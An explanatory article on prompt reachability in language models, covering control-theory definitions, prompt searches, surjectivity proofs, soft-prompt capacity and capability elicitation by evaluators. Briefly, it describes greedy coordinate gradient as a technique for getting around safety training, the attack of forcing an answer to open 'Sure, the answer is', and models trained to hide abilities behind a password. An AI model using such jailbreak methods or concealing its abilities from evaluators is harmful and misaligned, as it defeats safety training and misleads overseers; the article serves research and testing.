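# Prompt reachability and prompts that supply the answer

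## What is a prompt, and what does it mean for an output to be reachable?

A prompt is everything a language model receives before it begins its output, and an output is reachable if at least one possible prompt leads the model to produce it. A long enough prompt, or one found through enough search, can draw a very wide range of outputs from a model, including some that the model would almost never produce otherwise. So when somebody finds a prompt that leads a model to the right answer, the model may already have had the skill and the prompt brought it out, or the prompt may have contained the answer, openly or in disguise, and the model only reproduced it. Researchers on this subject borrow from control theory, information theory and AI testing, and much of their work is an attempt to tell these two cases apart.

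### Tokens, probabilities and greedy decoding

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model gives each possible next word a probability. In the book's example, the words "So long and thanks for" are followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write text, the model picks one of the possible words, adds it to the end, and computes new probabilities from the longer text. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model picks a special symbol that ends the output.

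Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Tokens correspond fairly closely to words in English but tend to be smaller in other languages. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words.

A program usually draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which in the example yields "all" and then "the" every time. Each prompt then has exactly one output, so whether a prompt produces a given text has a yes-or-no answer. Theorists tend to assume greedy decoding for this reason.

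The assumption of greedy decoding is less restrictive than it may seem. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, point out that if no prompt yields a text under greedy decoding, then no prompt yields it more than half the time under random sampling either. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if the product is above one half, every token's probability is too. Each token is then the most probable one at its step, and greedy decoding would choose it. The converse does not hold. If a text has twenty tokens, each the most probable at its step with probability 0.8, greedy decoding produces it every time, but random sampling produces it only about one time in a hundred.

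### Hard prompts, soft prompts and weights

A hard prompt is a sequence of ordinary tokens that anyone could type, whether or not it makes sense. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces hard prompts as human-readable instructions, but the definition used in its proofs allows any sequence of tokens, including gibberish.

A soft prompt is made of vectors instead of tokens. A network normally converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), but a researcher with access to the network can feed in vectors directly, and these need not match any text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, learned such vectors from labelled examples while keeping the model itself fixed. They found that this worked about as well as retraining the whole model once models had billions of parameters.

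Every hard prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, but most soft prompts have no hard equivalent. Meyer and colleagues use this to extend their results to hard prompts, since any limit that holds for soft prompts also holds for hard ones. But if a soft prompt gets a model to produce some text, a typed prompt may or may not be able to do the same.

Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. According to Jurafsky and Martin, prompting changes only the context and the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to its prediction. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways to control what a model writes: change the input, change the weights by further training, or sort and adjust the outputs afterwards.

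It may help to think of a model under greedy decoding as an enormous table, with every possible prompt on the left and its one output on the right. Further training changes the outputs, while prompting only picks a row. Many of the prompts contain the answer, so getting an answer by prompting doesn't show that it was already in the model, even though the table was complete beforehand.

### The control-theory picture

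Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system toward a desired state with a signal, called the control input. In a car's cruise control, the state is the speed and the control input is the throttle setting. Bhargava and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to language models. The state is all the text so far. At each step, either the person in control or the model adds one token. The output is the last few tokens of the final text.

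Usually nobody controls the whole text. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, an essay that accompanies the paper, gives the example of a software designer who writes a model's standing instructions but can't control what users type. The essay, like the paper, therefore splits the prompt into the imposed text x₀, which is given, and the control input u, which somebody chooses. In the paper's experiments, u comes first. Limits on prompt length here count only the tokens in u.

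An output y is reachable from x₀ if there is at least one prompt u for which the model, given u and then x₀, continues with y. The reachable set of x₀ contains all such outputs. If u may have at most k tokens, the set becomes Rₖ(x₀), which never shrinks as k rises, because every prompt allowed under a low limit is also allowed under a higher one. Meyer and colleagues use "accessible" for much the same idea, with soft prompts in place of hard ones. Bhargava and colleagues call a model output controllable if every sequence of tokens is reachable from every starting text. This is a very strong requirement. In the table picture, no text could be missing from the right-hand column for any x₀.

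For experiments they propose something milder. Take a collection of pairs, each with a starting text x₀ and a target y. The model is k-ε controllable on that collection if the share of targets that no prompt of at most k tokens reaches is at most ε:

Pr[ y ∉ Rₖ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

Suppose a collection has 200 pairs, the limit is ten tokens, and for six of the pairs no prompt within the limit reaches the target. Then ε is 6/200, or 0.03, and the model is 10-0.03 controllable on this collection. A perfectly controllable model would have an ε of zero.

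This definition allows each pair its own prompt. Yu and colleagues use a stricter notion, in which a task is a set of questions with answers and a single prompt must work for all of them. The difference is large because a prompt for one question can contain its answer, but a short prompt for a thousand questions has no room for a thousand answers. The definition also depends on whether a prompt exists, while researchers can only report whether they found one. Finding a prompt proves that its target is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove that the target is unreachable, so the share of targets that a search misses is an upper estimate of the true ε.

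### Prompt optimization

There are too many possible prompts to try them all. Bhargava and colleagues put the vocabulary of the Llama models at 30,000 tokens, which gives about 6 × 10⁴⁴ different ten-token prompts. Researchers therefore use prompt optimization methods, which search automatically for the prompt that scores best on a stated goal. They generally create variants of the current prompt, score each one, keep the best, and repeat. According to Bhargava and colleagues, the methods differ mainly in how they create the variants.

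The score can be the share of questions that the model gets right. It can also be a loss. Yu and colleagues use the average over all questions of −log(probability of the correct answer), which is low when the model gives the correct answers high probability. This loss reflects small improvements that a count of right answers would miss.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such search in full. The procedure runs a basic prompt for the task on a set of training examples, then gives the prompt and the questions the model got wrong to a language model, which writes revised versions. It scores the revisions on a separate validation set and keeps the best. After at most three rounds, it tests the winning prompt on a test set that the search has not used. The experiments gave the search 100, 200 or 300 examples, half for training and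 half for validation.

The third set consists of held-out problems, which played no part in writing, finding or choosing the prompt. Without them the final score would be hard to interpret. A prompt that lists the answers to a fixed set of questions can score as well on those questions as a prompt that gives sound advice, and the loop of proposing and scoring prompts does not favour the advice.

### One question, three prompts

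For example, the imposed text x₀ could be the question "47 × 86 =", whose answer is 4042. Here are three choices of u to put in front of it.

1. Nothing at all. The model receives only the question. Call this the plain prompt.
2. "Check the arithmetic before answering." Call this the general prompt.
3. "The answer to the next question is 4042. Repeat it." Call this the giveaway prompt.

Suppose the model continues all three with 4042 under greedy decoding. In control theory terms, the three cases are the same, because each shows that 4042 is in the question's reachable set, which is all the definition requires.

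Bhargava and colleagues exclude one trivial case, in which the person in control types the desired output into the text and then reads it back. This exclusion does not cover the giveaway prompt, because there the model itself writes the digits 4042 after the prompt has ended, even though the prompt already contained them.

If the plain prompt succeeds, the model can probably multiply, or has at least encountered this product before. If the plain prompt fails and the general prompt succeeds, the model probably has a latent skill, which is an ability already present in the trained model that ordinary prompts do not bring out. The general prompt's advice to check one's arithmetic contains no information about 47 or 86. Success with the giveaway prompt is evidence of little more than an ability to copy four digits. If the question changes to "53 × 68 =", the general prompt may still help, but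 the giveaway prompt will most likely still produce 4042 instead of the correct 3604.

Real cases are rarely this clear. A fourth choice of u could be "Note that 50 × 86 is 4300 and 3 × 86 is 258." This prompt does not contain 4042, but it supplies both products and leaves the model one subtraction. The answer comes partly from the prompt and partly from the model, and *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) tries to measure the prompt's share in bits. Prompts found by automatic search are even harder to classify. They can be strings of tokens that mean nothing to a human reader, and then nobody can tell by looking whether a prompt is of the second kind or the third.

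### Why evaluators need to know which kind they have

Reachability matters most to evaluators, who test what models can do, often with an eye to danger. They use the term elicitation for any method of getting a model to show its abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, and generating several answers to keep the best one. The Institute worries mainly about underestimating models. It cites research that equates the gains from such methods with those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation, so an evaluator who tries only a plain prompt may miss a great deal. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, treats a claim about a model's abilities that omits how the testers elicited them as a claim about one testing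 configuration only.

*The Elicitation Game* notes that some latent skills were discovered long after a model's release. Its experiments create such skills deliberately, by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The password is a purely general prompt because it unlocks the ability without containing any part of a solution.

But the more effort goes into prompts for a particular test, the more likely the opposite error becomes, in which some of the test's answers end up in the prompts and the evaluator credits the model with work the prompts did. This matters when the question is whether a model could help someone do harm, because anyone who writes a prompt that gives away the answer must already know it, and so gains nothing from the model. UK AISI therefore treats expertise as a variable, since malicious users differ in how much they know about a field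 and how well they can write prompts for it.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, distinguishes two kinds of failure in its guidelines for evaluators. METR calls a failure spurious if the model lacked facts that are useful everywhere, such as the current date or how its tools work, because adding the same text to every prompt would fix it. METR tells evaluators to repair these failures, or even to count the attempt as a success. It treats a failure as a real limitation if the model lacked a hint specific to one task, since no single text could help with all such failures. Evaluators may work on these with practice tasks, but any that occur in the final test still count. By this rule, the model gets credit for gains from a general prompt but not from a giveaway prompt. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet checked by experiment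 whether failures fall into these groups.

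## Can some prompt make a language model say anything?

The answer depends on what counts as a prompt. If a prompt can be vectors fed directly into the network, with a new one for every output token, there is a proof that the usual design of language model can be made to say anything. The evidence on typed prompts comes from experiments. Researchers who searched for special strings reached nearly all of the plausible tokens they targeted, but fewer than half of the tokens they picked without regard to plausibility. Researchers who typed ordinary requests found that small models often could not write a string of a requested length.

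### Meaningful sentences and arbitrary strings

Early in 2023, a company restricted access to its chatbot after users got it to write things that readers found spooky or outrageous. Starting from this incident, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues asked in *Taming AI Bots* (2023) whether a person who chooses the right prompts can steer such a bot into any state.

They counted a string as a state worth reaching only if a person could have spoken it and would understand it, since most strings are gibberish. This required a definition of meaning. They defined a meaning as a set of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent. "The shop is shut" and "The store has closed" might fall into one such set, and a bot that writes either sentence has reached that meaning. The classifier has to come from outside the text. In practice it comes from human judgments, and two people may judge the same sentence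 differently.

Soatto and colleagues conclude that if a model meets their conditions for being well trained, some prompt leads to every meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. They also argue that bots are controllable, which they define more strictly as being able to reach a meaning almost certainly, provided one considers only meanings. Both conclusions are deductions that hold only as far as the assumptions about training do. The researchers ran limited experiments on the assumptions, offered no experimental evidence for the conclusions, and called the paper a provisional first attempt. They also point out that a bot's designer can change how it samples tokens to keep it away from unwanted states, much as a robot's path planner keeps it away from obstacles.

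Automatic searches can produce gibberish prompts, and Soatto and colleagues had conceded that nobody can predict a bot's reachable set once it receives gibberish. Bhargava and colleagues therefore dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences and allowed any sequence of tokens as a prompt or an output. They ran searches to see which outputs they could reach.

### The experiment with ten-token prompts

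They used three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, where the number is the model's size in billions of weights. The starting texts x₀ came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and were 8 to 32 tokens long. For each one, they chose a target token and searched for a prompt u of at most ten tokens that would make the target the model's most probable next token when placed before x₀.

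The search began with prompts of up to three tokens. It tried every token in the vocabulary in front of x₀, kept the one that made the target most probable, and then tried every token in front of that one. For prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens, it switched to greedy coordinate gradient, a method other researchers had invented to get around models' safety training. This method starts from random tokens. It uses the network's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the target's probability, to shortlist 128 promising replacements for each position. It then tests 768 variants of the prompt, each with one token swapped, keeps the best, and repeats the procedure 34 times.

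Bhargava and colleagues ran this search on increasingly difficult targets. They started with the token that actually came next in the article, then used the 75 tokens the model rated most likely, and finally drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most likely token to the least likely.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token | 97.16% reached | 98.64% | 97.00% |
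| One of the model's own 75 likeliest | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| Drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is based on 5,000 pairs of starting text and target for each of the smaller models, but only 500 for Falcon-40b, which needs far more computation. The second row is based on 25 starting texts for the smaller models and ten for Falcon-40b. The third is based on 616 pairs.

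The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the true next token is often a strong candidate even without a prompt. The search also starts with one-token prompts rather than no prompt, so its successes include texts that the model would have continued correctly anyway.

The targets from the whole vocabulary are a harder test, and the search found no prompt for more than half of them. But among the tokens it reached, the unlikely ones did not need noticeably longer prompts than the likely ones. Some from the bottom of the ranking became the model's most likely output after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A token's low probability without a prompt is therefore weak evidence that no prompt can produce it.

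The true share of reachable tokens could be much higher than 46.43%. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, and the search tested about 26,000 of them for each target.

Some of the successes may also be one-token versions of the giveaway prompt, because models tend to repeat words that have already appeared and the search was free to include the target in a prompt. At the one-token stage, it tried every token in the vocabulary, including the target. Bhargava and colleagues chart the most common tokens in the prompts they found but do not report how often a prompt contained its own target. Copying can't explain all the successes, though, because if putting the target in front of x₀ were enough, the search would have succeeded with nearly every token.

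The biggest limitation is that every target was a single token. To produce a sentence, a prompt has to make the right token the top choice at every step. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work. Their theorem on what short prompts can't do covers only self-attention, one component of the network.

### A proof for input vectors

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) use proof instead of search. They treat a neural network as a function from vectors to vectors and ask whether it is surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Doubling is surjective on the real numbers, but squaring is not, because no real number has −1 as its square.

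Most current language models consist of a stack of blocks of the form

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Here x is the vector that enters the block and f is the block's own computation, either self-attention or a small network. LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard length and then applies a learned stretch and shift. The final "+ x" adds the original vector back to the result. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that such a block can produce any vector y whatsoever:

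1. However large x is, LN(x) stays within a fixed distance of zero, because the rescaling removes the size of x.
2. The function f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, and a continuous function has bounded outputs on a closed, bounded region. So there is a number M that the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds.
3. To produce y, somebody has to find an x with f(LN(x)) + x = y. This is the same as x = y − f(LN(x)).
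4. Call the right-hand side F(x). Its length is at most the length of y plus M. Now take a ball around zero whose radius is slightly larger than that. F sends every point of the ball to a point in the same ball.
5. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball into itself has at least one point that it sends to itself. At this point x equals F(x), so the block's output is exactly y.

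Suppose x is a single number and a block outputs x + c(x), where c(x) varies continuously and always lies between −5 and 5. If the target is 100, the output is at most 100 at x = 95 and at least 100 at x = 105. Because the output varies continuously, it must equal 100 for some x from 95 to 105. Brouwer's theorem gives the same result when x has thousands of entries.

A stack of these blocks has the same property. One finds an input vector for which the last block outputs y, then an input for which the block before it outputs that vector, and so on back to the first block. The same argument works for a whole sequence of vectors at once.

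Jiang and Haghtalab get from vectors to text using the fact that a model scores each token by comparing its final vector with that token's own vector. If the final vector is a large multiple of a token's vector, that token's probability is close to one, as long as no other token scores as high in that direction. The network can produce any final vector, including this one.

The proof requires only that f be continuous, so it applies equally to a trained model and to one with random weights. Jiang and Haghtalab remark that even the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective. The surjectivity comes entirely from the layer normalization and the added x. They also prove that self-attention alone is not surjective in general.

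### GPT-2 and a news sentence from 2025

Jiang and Haghtalab tested this on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They took 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words from the vocabulary. For each text, they searched for input vectors that would make the model output it.

They found the vectors one position at a time. The procedure starts with a vector of zeros and adjusts it in 200 small steps until the network's output at that position matches the vector of the wanted token. It then fixes this input and moves on to the next position. The procedure took about ten seconds per token and succeeded with all 45 texts.

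GPT-2 cannot have seen the news sentences in training, so the paper advises caution about treating a reproduced text as evidence of what was in a model's training data. The random strings are just as informative, because the method worked on them as well as on the news. Every output token had its own input vector, which the procedure had tuned for that token with access to the finished text. GPT-2 also never generated text in the usual sense, because it never read back a token it had written.

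### Where the proof stops

Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorem assumes direct control of the input vectors, as with a soft prompt, and that the x in the proof need not match any token. Ordinary generation also differs from the theorem's setting because the model's own output becomes part of its next input.

They prove that surjectivity fails in that second situation, even if someone controls every vector in the prompt. Each block adds only a bounded amount to the vector at each position, so the whole stack can move a vector by at most some distance C. When the model produces its second output, the input at the newest position is its first output. The second output must therefore lie within C of the first, whatever the prompt's content or length.

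This result means that the general guarantee no longer applies once a model generates text step by step, but it doesn't identify any text that is out of reach. In the proof, the network reads back its raw output vector, while a real model turns that vector into a token and reads the token. The guarantee still holds if the model receives new outside input at every step. For a common design of robot controller, which receives a new observation before each movement, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that almost any sequence of movements has a sequence of observations that leads to it.

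They conclude from this that developers shouldn't rely on training alone to prevent harmful outputs and should also consider filtering outputs. They add that a suitable input may exist and still be hard to find. Attackers gain little from making a model repeat a text they already know, but in some attacks they need to force only the opening of an answer, such as "Sure, the answer is". The opening contains no information, but a model that begins this way is more likely to continue with material the attacker did not know.

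### What ordinary requests can do

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Apple, sample normal inputs in *GENCTRL* instead of searching for special ones. They treat a conversation as a control process in which the starting state is an opening text and the control inputs are the user's requests. They measure a property of the output, such as its length or formality, rather than its exact text.

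They sort the possible values of the property into N bins and send the model a random sample of requests. A bin counts as reachable if requests of this kind land in it with at least a probability p. The tester also chooses δ, the acceptable risk of missing such a bin. The number of requests m must then satisfy

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

Suppose there are ten bins, p is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The chance that none of the m requests lands in a given reachable bin is at most 0.9ᵐ, so the chance that at least one reachable bin stays empty is at most 10 × 0.9ᵐ. This bound is 0.0515 for 50 requests and 0.0464 for 51, so the tester needs 51. The formula requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, but rare outputs take many more requests: with p at 0.01, the tester needs 528.

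For a property to be controllable, requests must also work from different openings. Cheng and colleagues took 61 opening texts and kept only the values that a model reached from all of them. Coverage is their term for the share of the whole range that these values make up. The table gives the coverage for three small models under greedy decoding. The first request contained five worked examples, and the conversations ran for five turns. After an unsatisfactory answer, the model received automatic feedback and a request to try again. On the formality task, for example, the feedback was that its text was too formal or too informal.

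| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average word length, from 2 to 10 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| An even or an odd number | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

No model did best on every task, and success on one task did not predict success on another. Gemma3-4B covered the whole range of formality but failed on one half of the even-or-odd task. Without the worked examples, none of the three models covered the whole range of formality. The best of four image generators typically missed by about 3.5 objects when asked for a specific number, from 0 to 20, on a white background.

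Some of these failures come from the test's settings. When Cheng and colleagues let the models sample tokens at random, all three reached a coverage of 1.00 on the even-or-odd task, and SmolLM3-3B went from 0.18 to 0.51 on word length. In the Qwen family, coverage also rose between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights, so much larger models probably do better. But without examples, even the 14-billion-weight model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

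Coverage also doesn't measure how well a model follows a request. One of the image generators produced the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation of its images had almost no relation to what was requested.

Cheng and colleagues looked closely at three of Qwen3-4B's conversations about formality and found that the model tended to take the example closest to the requested level and change a few words. When asked for a text that was 25.65% formal, it began with "wow i'm so tired of this weather". The prompt's example for 25% was "Wow I'm so tired". The model therefore reached full coverage with examples partly because it had five texts of graded formality to copy from.

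### Why the findings are compatible

Bhargava and colleagues, like Jiang and Haghtalab, ask whether any input leads to a given output. Cheng and colleagues ask what happens with the inputs that a particular kind of user would type. A model can produce an output for some input but not for the inputs those users would type. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input led to each formality level they requested, such as near zero for a story, so a level that a model failed to produce in their experiment was still reachable in Bhargava and colleagues' sense.

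The two approaches also differ in what the prompt must do. Bhargava and colleagues searched separately for each pair of starting text and target, and one success was enough. Cheng and colleagues wanted one way of asking to work from 61 different openings, so a string that works by accident with one opening would not pass their test.

Their sampling would not find such a string in any case. A ten-token sequence of the kind that greedy coordinate gradient finds has practically no chance of appearing among ordinary requests, so its probability is far below any p that a tester could feasibly test. The sampling bound can show that an output is rare or absent for the chosen kind of request, but Cheng and colleagues warn that it does not carry over to another kind. A search can find outputs that sampling misses, but it gives little indication of how often anybody would reach them.

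A prompt that gives away the answer would easily fix many of the failures in the table. A user who wants seven characters and keeps getting eight can type out seven and ask the model to repeat them, but then the user has done the counting.

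## How long must such a prompt be, and how hard is it to find?

Typed prompts must be about as long as the output if they are to produce every possible text. Shorter ones can produce only a tiny share of long texts, and the model's weights determine which. Soft prompts can be far shorter than their outputs, because a single vector can hold as much information as hundreds of tokens or more. Yu and colleagues prove that no fast method finds a suitable typed prompt in every case, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe is true.

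### Counting typed prompts

Under greedy decoding each prompt has exactly one output, so a set of prompts can't reach more outputs than it has members. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000¹⁰ (10⁴⁷) prompts of at most ten tokens and 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) strings of 100 tokens. Even if no two prompts shared an output, they would reach at most about one in 10⁴²³ of those strings. This limit holds for any network with this vocabulary, however large or well trained.

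Even with a limit of 99 tokens, all but about one string in 50,000 remain unreachable. If a model copies reliably, the prompt needs only the string itself and an instruction to repeat it, which take slightly more than 100 tokens in total. So for almost every string, a giveaway prompt is close to the shortest prompt that produces it.

Short prompts still often produce long texts. "List the numbers from 1 to 200" takes about ten tokens and yields several hundred. The model is already disposed to produce that list, so the prompt only has to distinguish it from the other texts the model would produce for some short prompt. If somebody fixes a 100-token text in advance and a ten-token prompt then produces it, luck is not a plausible explanation, and most of the text must have come from the model. This inference fails if they choose the text after seeing the output, because every prompt produces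 something.

Yu and colleagues prove a version that does not need greedy decoding. They count an answer as reachable if some prompt brings the loss on it down to α or less, which means that the model gives it a probability of at least e^−α. Since the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, a single prompt can do this for at most e^α answers. If prompts are at most half as long as the answer, then as answers get longer, the number of possible answers soon exceeds the number of prompts times e^α, so some answers must be unreachable. With α = 10, a probability of about one in 22,000, every transformer has an unreachable answer at every length above 20 tokens. The same holds if half is replaced by any fixed fraction slightly below one, with a different minimum length.

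They also prove that a short prompt's influence fades over a long answer. If the prompt's length grows no faster than the square root of the answer's length, then for any given transformer, the average loss per token with the prompt gets arbitrarily close to the loss without it as the answer gets longer. The prompt can still change the start of the answer a great deal. The theorem gives no figure for how long the answer must be for a real model.

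### Counting vectors

Soft prompts have no vocabulary to count, so Meyer and colleagues count the prompts that a model can tell apart. Suppose that a prompt consists of m vectors with d entries each, and that every entry lies between −r and r. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they assume that the model treats two values as the same if both fall into the same interval of width ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the share of missed targets in k-ε controllability.) Each entry then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, and there are dm entries. The number of accessible outputs is therefore at most

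(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

With |V| tokens in the vocabulary, there are |V|ⁿ strings of n tokens. Some strings must be inaccessible as soon as

n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln|V|

Everything to the right of m is a constant of the model, so the length limit grows linearly with the number of vectors. Beyond that limit, each extra token multiplies the number of strings by |V| while the number of prompts stays the same, so the largest possible accessible share falls exponentially.

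Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million weights, has d = 768 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Meyer and colleagues estimate r at 63.62 from the network's final vectors on random prompts, and set ε at 2⁻¹⁰, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in 16-bit arithmetic. These values give a limit of about 836 output tokens per vector. Counting typed prompts instead gives a limit of one output token per prompt token.

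### Cramming a text into one vector

The theory followed an experiment by Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), described in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze a model, placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector until the model predicted that text. They tuned a separate vector for each text, and counted a length as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. The table gives the longest successful length for one vector.

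| Model | Passages from books | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

The models may have seen the books in training, so Kuratov and colleagues repeated the test on fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, with almost the same results. Random words are a stricter test, because knowledge of language doesn't help to predict them, and a single vector still stored nearly 800 tokens of them for the largest model. The vectors behave much more like compressed copies than like instructions.

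The vector can store longer passages from books than passages of random words because the model can predict part of a book without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues found that the vector removes a roughly constant amount of the model's uncertainty, whatever the kind of text. If the model's uncertainty about a text is below that amount, the vector can store the whole text.

A one-vector prompt can also hold far more information than a one-token prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, a vector has 2,048 entries, which take up 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most about 17 bits, so the vector has room for at most 1,931 tokens. On books, the tuned vector raised the number of correctly predicted tokens by about 426, or 22% of this maximum.

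The amount of text that can be stored grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, though somewhat more slowly. With Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 128 vectors would hold all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B, but they have not tested this.

Meyer and colleagues repeated the procedure with one to five vectors and a stricter test. They let the model write the whole string under greedy decoding and accepted only an exact match. Kuratov and colleagues had given the model the correct preceding text at every step, so a wrong prediction did not affect the next one. Meyer and colleagues tried 20 strings for each combination of string length and number of vectors.

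Success stayed high up to a critical string length and then dropped sharply. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the length at which half of the strings succeeded grew almost exactly linearly with the number of vectors, for both books and random tokens. For Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2, success did not show the clean exponential drop that the theory predicts, but this length still grew roughly linearly with the number of vectors.

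The predicted slope is much less accurate than the predicted shape. Across seven models, the simple formula gave 7.8 to 20.4 times as many tokens per vector as the experiment on books. A refined version takes into account that a model's vectors fill only part of the available space and that tokens divide this space very unevenly. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one token is the top choice in about 81% of it. The refinement reduced the ratio to between 4.6 and 10.8. The paper's abstract claims a factor below 10, but the refined ratio is above 10 for two of the seven models.

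Some of the gap may arise because the experiment's search can miss suitable vectors. The true slope lies between the two figures.

### How many answers one tuned prompt can store

A useful prompt usually has to work for many questions. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how many question-answer pairs a single soft prompt can store so that the model answers each question correctly. The number grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length divided by the length of a pair, so storing twice as many pairs of the same length requires about twice as many vectors.

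The length of a typed list of the pairs also grows in proportion to their number. The cramming results suggest that tuned vectors can shorten the prompt by a large constant factor, but that factor does not grow with the size of the task.

Earlier researchers had proved that a suitably built transformer can use a prompt to store a set of pairs. Meyer and colleagues calculated that one such construction needs a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) entries to store two pairs of size two. Their own limits apply to any transformer, including trained ones.

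### A ceiling for prompts of any length

Both papers by Meyer and colleagues also argue that a model's outputs are limited no matter how long the prompt is. The proof in the 2026 paper treats a long prompt as a mixture of vectors and assumes that the model can't distinguish two mixtures that are close enough. Under this assumption, the model can distinguish only finitely many prompts, even if they can be any length, so it can produce only finitely many outputs.

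This assumption is much stronger than limited precision, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. They also offer a weaker assumption, that deleting or duplicating some small fraction of the prompt's tokens does not change the model's output. If that fraction is one in 10,000, the model gives the same output for a string of 10,000 tokens and for the same string with one token missing, so it can't copy both exactly. This weaker assumption therefore already implies the failure to copy long strings that the theorem is meant to explain.

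To test the length limit, they further trained several models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, until the models copied 50-token strings perfectly or reached 10,000 training steps. They then tested the models on longer strings. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that differed between models, then collapsed.

The collapse is consistent with a ceiling but is weak evidence for one. A model can fail to copy a string that some other prompt would make it produce, and these models had been trained to copy only short strings. The predicted ceiling is also far beyond the lengths tested. With the values for Pythia-160M, the formula gives a length that is a number with more than 4,000 digits, while every string in the copying test fitted into the model's context window, the longest text it can process. Meyer and colleagues leave a numerical test of this theorem to future work.

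### Why this agrees with the proof that every output has an input

Jiang and Haghtalab's proof that any output can be produced by some input vectors doesn't contradict these limits, because it assumes exact real numbers. A single real number has infinitely many digits and could in principle encode a whole library, but a computer rounds it to about 16 bits.

Their proof also relies on controlling the input at every position, whereas Meyer and colleagues control only the first m vectors. The GPT-2 experiment is also consistent with the counting formula, because it used one tuned vector per output token, which is hundreds of times more than the formula requires for a model of similar size.

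### How far a few tokens can steer one layer

The counting argument limits how many outputs are reachable but doesn't show which ones. Bhargava and colleagues prove a theorem that can rule out a particular output, but only for a single layer of self-attention, the component that passes information between the vectors at different positions.

The layer receives the imposed text x₀ and k control tokens. First, compute the layer's output from the imposed text alone. Split this output into a part that points in the direction of the desired output and a part at right angles to it, and call the second part Y⊥. The control tokens have to cancel Y⊥, and each can contribute only a limited amount. The desired output is therefore unreachable if, at any position of the imposed text,

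‖Y⊥‖ > k × γ

Here ‖Y⊥‖ is the length of Y⊥, and γ depends on the imposed text, the layer's weights and the largest size allowed for the control vectors. The available steering, kγ, grows linearly with k, the number of control tokens. If ‖Y⊥‖ is 6 and γ is 0.5, the theorem rules out every prompt of fewer than twelve tokens.

The theorem gives only a condition under which control fails, so it does not guarantee that twelve tokens are enough. It may also rule out very little in practice, because γ contains an exponential of the sizes of the weights and vectors and can be very large. A language model stacks many such layers with other components in between, and Bhargava and colleagues present the theorem as a step towards results for whole models.

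### The cost of finding a prompt

Even when a short prompt exists, someone has to find it. Researchers can tune a soft prompt by gradually adjusting its numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, and Meyer and colleagues used 3,000 such steps per string. They considered a direct search over typed prompts, whose tokens can't be adjusted gradually, infeasible. Bhargava and colleagues asked in 2023 how much computation it takes to control a model, and Yu and colleagues answer part of that question for hard prompts.

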